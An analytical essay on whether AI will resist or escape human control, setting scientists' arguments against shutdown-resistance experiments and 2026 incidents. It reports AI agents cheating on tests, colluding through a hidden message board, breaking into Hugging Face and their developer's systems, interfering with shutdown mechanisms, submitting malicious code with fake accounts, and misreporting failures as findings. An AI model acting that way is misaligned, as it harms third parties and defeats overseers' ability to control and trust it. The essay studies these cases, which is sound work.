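AI models still fail at some hacking tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

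The limits are clearer in office work. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, gave models its own everyday tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

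Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the staff standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These results support a limited inability argument, that current models cannot take over a researcher's job without someone checking their work. That matters for thresholds on automated AI research, where a model that misreads its own mistakes will waste a lot of effort. But Epoch sets a high pass mark, counting a task as failed if a manager would send the work back, whereas an attacker can discard nine bad attempts and use the tenth. Models are also passing some of the tasks. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work.

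The November results also show that an AI's failure in one field tells us little about its ability in another. In the same month, GPT-6.2 Astra fell short on all of Epoch's office tasks and broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts.

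## Arguments that AI will not resist or escape control

A model that can break into a well-protected network may still be harmless if it never uses that skill against its operators. Several prominent scientists have argued that it never would. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine could become very intelligent, but they deny that people would lose control of it.

### No evolution, no will to power

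The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, set out the best-known version of this argument in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors, but that intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal, and does not supply the goal. They pointed to orangutans, which are among the cleverest animals but live mostly alone, and whose females do not seek dominance. Animals want to survive, they argued, because natural selection built that instinct into them, and AI systems never went through natural selection. In AI, therefore, "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and people can set whatever goals they like.

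The psychologist Steven Pinker had made the same case a year earlier, in a book extract that Popular Science published as *We're told to fear robots*. He wrote that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an old comic strip, who cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Zador and LeCun assume that a drive for survival or power has to come from evolution or from a designer who adds it on purpose. Their argument is narrower than the article's title suggests. It concerns machines that decide for themselves to take over, and they expected real harm from AI weapons and from failures in life-critical systems. They called a takeover unlikely in one place but were firmer in their last sentence, writing that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command".

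One objection to the premise is that AI does evolve, since companies copy the models that do well and drop the rest. *The Selfish Machine* finds this objection weaker than it looks, because people choose which traits to keep, as they do when they breed farm animals.

The main reply does without evolution altogether. Many different goals give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach them once it is off. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It could disable the switch first, but there is a 1 per cent chance that this would spoil the errand. Its chances of success are then

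leave the switch alone: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

A robot whose only goal is the coffee will disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The numbers would be the same if the task were curing cancer. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, makes this argument briefly in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive.

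Critics answer that designers can make tampering unattractive. In the example, a penalty worth more than 0.09 of a successful errand makes the robot leave the switch alone. They also object that the argument describes a machine that maximises one score, whereas a real system may never consider its own switch. Both points are fair, but the question is then whether developers can reliably train in the right penalties. That is an engineering question, and the fact that AI did not evolve doesn't settle it.

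### The off switch

Pinker wrote that even an AI that wanted power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human help. He noted that in the film *2001*, an astronaut disables the murderous computer HAL with a screwdriver. He also borrowed a point from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, that an AI that designs a faster chip still needs a factory, power and materials from all over the world to make it. He advised against building a computer that is malevolent, always on and tamper-proof.

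Others have argued that people will have enough time to keep AI under control. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker expected progress so slow that humans would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". In *Apocalypse AI* (2017), Shermer likewise expected plenty of time to build fail-safe systems.

This is a design claim that depends mostly on assumptions about people. Somebody has to notice the problem in time, the switch has to reach every copy of the system, and whoever is in charge has to be willing to use it, even though stopping may cost a great deal of money. Isolating the system instead works only if it is actually cut off. Naam's point about factories is sound, but it covers only an AI that tries to improve its own hardware very quickly, not one that steals a password, which requires no factory.

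### Understanding what people meant

Pinker's third argument targeted stories in which an AI follows an order too literally, such as one that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole world into them. He called such stories self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its owners wanted. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals.

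This has held up well as a prediction about language. Today's models rarely misread an ordinary request the way AIs do in those stories. But the argument depends on an unstated premise that a system which understands what people want will also do it, and this is inconsistent with Pinker's own first argument. If "being smart is not the same as wanting something", then a system can understand a person's wishes without sharing them, and a very intelligent one could know exactly what its instructions meant and do something else.

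### Experiments with shutdown

The most direct tests of whether AI models would interfere with a shutdown came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 2025 its researchers gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. The models were able to alter the shutdown mechanism, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still altered the mechanism in 7 of 100 runs.

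Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to permit a shutdown, but not which took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Clearer and stronger wording made a large difference, as the critics had said. But under some conditions a model interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to follow that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

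Ambiguity therefore explains some of these results well but not others. None of them requires a wish to survive, since a model that has learned to finish its task will treat a shutdown as an obstacle. Such behavior still weakens the second argument, which depends on the switch working regardless of why a model interferes with it.

Other experiments are weaker evidence. Quanta Magazine describes one in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy whatever the consequences, then let it find a company email saying that it was about to be shut down for doing so. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to another server. Hinton concluded from the test that such systems "want to survive like we do". That conclusion seems unsupported, because the researchers had given the chatbot both a motive to escape and a way to do it.

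### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated computers and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was one running copy of a model, working on its own task. OpenAI published one of the two main accounts, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day and is by three outside investigators from the testing organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research. They worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. When they write that agents "believed" or "wanted" something, they are going by what the agents wrote while reasoning.

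The agents were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Some cannot be solved in the way the instructions require. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about one in twenty were GPT-5.6 Sol.

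The agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was marked. They had already got the answers by cheating, but they thought the marking program would read their records and fail them for it. They hoped to find clues about the program on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed.

This incident is evidence against all three arguments. The agents had a drive even though they had no evolutionary past. OpenAI had trained the main model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to a passage that CyberScoop quotes from the company's technical report. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had rewarded it. Nobody intended to build a system that would attack another company, but the persistence its designers wanted led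 it to do so when the task was impossible. Many agents also gathered passwords and access they had no clear use for, because these might help later, as the argument about subgoals predicts.

The agents also understood their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server", one wrote, meaning that Hugging Face was off limits. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it amounted to deception. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that told one.

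The dates are the best evidence about the off switch. Most of them come from OpenAI, but the date of the 27 June alert comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices |
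| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises another alert, and staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the shared store and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 13–19 July | Agents gain control of part of OpenAI's own research systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |

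OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point in those two months. Those who saw the early signs did not stop the work, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the signs meant. OpenAI has since calculated that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. The company used that system on many training runs but not on these tests. In 2018 Pinker wrote, correctly, that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". The programs he had in mind played games and captioned photographs, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how later systems that could write and run their own code would behave.

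The investigators' findings have limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI defined the period they examined and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later found in a test that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its systems when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

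### The AI Security Institute's incident

In a similar incident two weeks later, from 25 to 28 July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real people and organisations while Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing their hacking skills. The institute counted 19 such cases in 122 attempts, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm to anyone.

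The UK AISI cybertesting incident was not an escape, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told them to stay off the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs. An obvious defence is that the model thought everything was part of the exercise.

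The institute tested that defence by recreating the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model did often conclude that its targets were simulated, but for reasons that did not hold up. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, although newer Claude models attacked less often.

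Nobody knows whether the model's written reasoning caused its actions, so that reasoning does not show that the model was looking for an excuse. The result still counts against the third argument. If the model can give the right answer when asked, it has the understanding that Pinker described, but that understanding did not control what it did.

Isolation can also fail because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet, but somebody had misconfigured the computers and left them online, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier to get out.

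Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. Accident inquiries usually lack such a count, and this one suggests that such behaviour is rare overall. It doesn't give a useful failure rate, because in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity to do comparable damage. Claude also did much of the searching, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases.

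*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, also provides reassuring evidence. It tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It confirmed no case of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research.

### Whether anyone had ruled it out

Nobody with authority seems to have said before the break-in at Hugging Face that such an escape could not happen, so it does not belong among the failed impossibility arguments. Zador and LeCun came closest. They wrote well in advance and LeCun had authority, but they argued that machines would not want to rule people, and did not discuss agents that break out of a test in order to pass it. Pinker wrote explicitly that nobody can promise that a catastrophe will never happen, and that his article contained "no such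 assurance".

OpenAI said afterwards that it had "tested and validated" the isolated computers, but testing a barrier is not the same as claiming it is unbreakable. Specialists considered escape a real possibility well before July. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released a test of whether agents can break out of such computers, which it lists in *Updates on AISI's work*. One of the outside investigators later published a personal account in Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but being surprised by an event does not mean having ruled it out.

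OpenAI ran its tests on the false assumptions that the barrier would hold and that the agents could not talk to each other. This resembles TEPCO's lack of preparation for a long blackout more than AECL's letters to hospitals, although TEPCO, unlike OpenAI, could cite a written guideline.

The agents also did not escape permanently. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and the agents that noticed mostly waited or told the others. OpenAI began stopping the runs six days later, and neither account describes an agent resisting shutdown. Nobody has yet observed a lasting loss of control, in which people try to stop a system and cannot.

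The evidence for a stable wish to survive is even weaker. On the message board, agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath", and it did. Another hesitated over giving up its remaining time, then agreed because it thought its task was already lost. Unlike an animal with a survival instinct, a system that values staying on only as a means to something else might reason this way. Such a system would still have a reason to resist being switched off whenever it had a chance of finishing its task.

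## What the accident record implies for AI

AI models have little in common with reactors, radiotherapy machines or hydrogen bombs. The record of past accidents is relevant to AI, if at all, because people defend AI with similar arguments, which may have similar weaknesses.

### Why the record might carry over

Physicists who dismissed the danger from colliders could rely on theories that decades of experiments had tested, and on old stars that had survived similar collisions. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained AI model will do. Developers find out mostly by testing, and each test covers one model at one time. Airliners change slowly, so most of their design has been in service for decades. AI models change faster, and by December 2026 they had hacking skills that no tester had seen in April.

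AI companies also write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) points this out and compares it with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers when they raised concerns.

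According to *Unsafe at any AUC* by Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), Boeing told regulators that the software worked well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. AECL made the same mistake when it reused software from an older radiotherapy machine that had more interlocks.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for how an organisation gradually comes to accept a breach of its safety standards because nothing has gone wrong yet. OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue after the early alerts of 2026 fits that description. The complaint about self-assessment is a little too strong, since outside bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute now test the leading models too, but a company can still decide what to do about most of the results.

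### The Challenger comparison

The philosopher Huw Price compares warnings about AI with the warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-ring seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned their managers about the seals six months earlier. The night before the launch, they argued for hours for a delay, and at first the managers agreed. After NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", the managers overruled their engineers.

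NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights, or about one in 68, eventually ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, concludes from cases like this that, as a general rule, the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks, because missing a real one does so much harm. Price thinks the journal *Nature* broke the rule in a 2023 editorial that dismissed talk of AI wiping out humanity as "fearmongering". He thinks dismissing that risk requires a much higher standard of proof than taking it seriously.

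He suggests the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. That number is hard to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of a flight. A risk of one in 10 million per model would be very different from the same risk per year.

Price concedes that the cases differ. The Thiokol engineers were experts on the very part that failed, while scientists who warn about AI are mostly talking about machines nobody has built yet, so their warnings are weaker evidence. But NASA had people whose job was to weigh the engineers' advice, and AI had no such institutions when Price was writing. AI could also endanger eight billion people, compared with the seven aboard the shuttle.

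One objection is that the engineers had objective evidence for their probabilities and AI researchers do not. Price replies that this is a difference of degree, because nobody had run large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and decision makers often have to work with experts' rough judgements. This is true, but the engineers did have physical evidence from the eroded seals they found after earlier flights. AI researchers now have some evidence of this kind too, from the break-ins of 2026, but it concerns agents that escape from tests and bears only indirectly on whether AI could kill everyone.

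### What a refuted argument leaves open

The first objection to the comparison is that people remember these accidents because they were disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them so well, and say that the cases show how such failures happen, not how often. They also admit that the signs of drift they see in AI companies, such as departing safety researchers and rewritten safety policies, would look much the same if the companies were learning from experience. They suggest a study, which nobody has yet done, of whether companies change their policies after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or relax them after a competitor's move, which would suggest drift.

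A more basic problem is that refuting "it cannot happen" shows only that it can. The break-in at Hugging Face proved that AI agents can leave a test and attack another company, but it did not show that agents could escape permanently, or how likely that is. Similarly, the flaw in the proof that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning leaves open whether anyone will. Even if every argument for the safety of AI turned out to be unsound, we would still need separate evidence to estimate the danger.

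People also disagree about which danger the accidents resemble. Kroll and colleagues draw lessons for AI from Challenger, Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Therac-25, but they reject the whole question of existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity. They think it distracts from organisations that rush their work, reward the wrong things and ignore known hazards. Their example is a program that American health services used to find patients who needed extra care. It used past spending to measure illness, and because Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, it underestimated how ill they were.

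Their reading fits the accidents well, since in most of them somebody had described the danger beforehand. But it is an argument about what deserves attention, and it gives no reason to think a larger disaster is impossible. An organisation that ignores small hazards could ignore large ones for the same reasons.

Comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of such work object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Hatz answers that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Comparing safety arguments is useful for the same reason. Investigators could inspect an eroded seal and reconstruct how it failed, but tracing the cause of an AI model's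 behaviour is much harder, so a mistake in a safety argument about AI may take longer to find.

### Alarms that proved unfounded

People who predict disasters make mistakes too, as the NRC did in 1979 when its staff feared that a hydrogen bubble would explode. A better documented case involves a virus rather than a technology. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

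Health officials had several reasons to expect an epidemic. One theory held that major epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977. Every known new strain had also caused one. This pattern may have been another example of selection, because a strain that infected a few people and died out would probably have escaped notice. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of 135 million dollars. About 40 million people got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

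One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others feared that stored vaccine would reach people too late, as most of the vaccine had in 1957. Both positions were reasonable, and the officials had to decide before they could know who was right.

Governments may rarely regulate risks that turn out not to be real. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They found only four clear false alarms: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food to kill germs, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

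They conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but they counted only false alarms that led to regulation. They left out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, for example, because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, but by then fewer British parents were having their children vaccinated. A count of all unfounded alarms would therefore be well above four.

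Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) examines the warnings behind 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971. According to Resources' review of the book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. Among other alarms, the warning that certain refrigerant gases destroy the ozone layer has held up, but the fear that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia has not.

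By that test, warnings about AI are a mixed group. Some come from leading scientists and others from campaigners, and the most serious go well beyond what anyone has observed in an experiment. Mazur's book also covers only warnings that became public controversies, so its 13 in 31 is not a failure rate for warnings in general.

### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens some enormous harm if he refuses. The man does not believe the threat, but if he decides by multiplying probability by harm, the stranger can always name a harm large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Critics of Price's rule say it puts everyone in the man's position, because people who must take every tiny chance of catastrophe seriously could never launch anything.

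Price accepts this point as reasonable, and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He adds that the point hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

The objection also has less force if only people now alive count. A one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which would not justify stopping a useful technology. The objection regains its full force if we count everyone who might ever be born, because the harm then has no clear limit. But a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive would mean 80 million expected deaths, which is serious even without counting future generations. Price's answer therefore depends on whether figures like 1 per cent mean anything.

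### The dispute over numerical estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they do not. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways to arrive at a probability:

- **From past cases:** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Human extinction through AI has no similar cases.
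- **From a theory:** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of many small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.
- **From judgement:** A forecaster can simply give a number, but then other people have no means of checking it.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a tournament in late 2022, forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other on the question. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with a strong record in forecasting. Estimates near the top of the experts' range were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the forecasters' range.

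A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust their forecast of a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who says 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record. The penalty for underestimating, however, has no limit, and a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero can never recover if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor take this asymmetry as a reason why forecasts of AI disaster may be too high, but it is also a good reason never to forecast that something is impossible.

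They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restricting AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting under the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. The objection seems right, because the lack of a reliable estimate is not evidence that the risk is low.

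Price wants a higher standard of proof for people who dismiss the risk, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe could do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor instead apply the higher standard to people who want restrictions, because they think a government should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. How much evidence is needed depends largely on how burdensome the precaution is. TEPCO could have bought spare batteries based on an uncertain estimate of wave height, whereas a ban on AI development would need much better evidence.

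### Impossible, unlikely or slow

Some well-known sceptics about AI do not argue that disaster is impossible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, and want society to become much better at withstanding the harm it might do. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word did not mean that AI would have little effect.

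Different evidence counts against each kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | No AI model can break into a well-protected network unaided | One success |
| Likelihood | AI has a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 | Many comparable cases, which do not exist |
| Pace | AI will transform medicine only as fast as trials and hospitals allow | Institutions that change much faster than expected |

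The accident record bears most directly on the first row. The attack on Hugging Face refutes nothing that Kapoor and colleagues say about pace.

A claim that change will be slow can have the same effect as an impossibility argument if people use it to put off preparing. Steven Pinker's assurance that humans would be holding the screwdriver at every stage had this effect. Slow institutions also delay some effects more than others. A hospital has to approve a new drug before patients benefit from it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having to adopt them first. Kapoor and colleagues' call for stronger defences is consistent with this.

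### The same error rate on both sides

Arguments that AI is deadly deserve the same doubt as arguments that it is safe. Ord and colleagues note that, under their formula, allowing for error raises a probability estimate near zero and lowers one near certainty.

Suppose that one report argues that a certain AI catastrophe is impossible, and another that it is 99 per cent certain. A reader gives each report a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If a report is flawed, the reader falls back on the estimate they would have made without it, say 10 per cent. Then

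"impossible": (0 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01

"nearly certain": (0.99 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.901

The estimates were 99 percentage points apart and are now about 89 apart. With more doubt, they move closer together:

| Chance of a serious flaw | After the "impossible" report | After the "nearly certain" report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 90.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 54.5% |

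Both columns approach 10 per cent because that was the reader's starting point. With a starting point of 50 per cent, they would approach 50 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of a flaw would give 5 per cent and 94.1 per cent. The inputs are all guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, so the results are only as reliable as the reader's judgement.

The correction can change decisions at both extremes. Raising the estimated chance of a catastrophe from zero to 1 per cent gives a reader a reason to prepare for it. A reader who lowers the estimate from 99 to 90 per cent still expects a catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding it has risen from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, so giving up makes much less sense.

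There is no obvious reason to think the pessimistic report is more reliable. To show that a catastrophe is nearly certain, someone has to rule out almost every way people could prevent it, just as someone arguing that it is impossible has to rule out every way it could happen. The pessimist's theory of AI is also no better tested.
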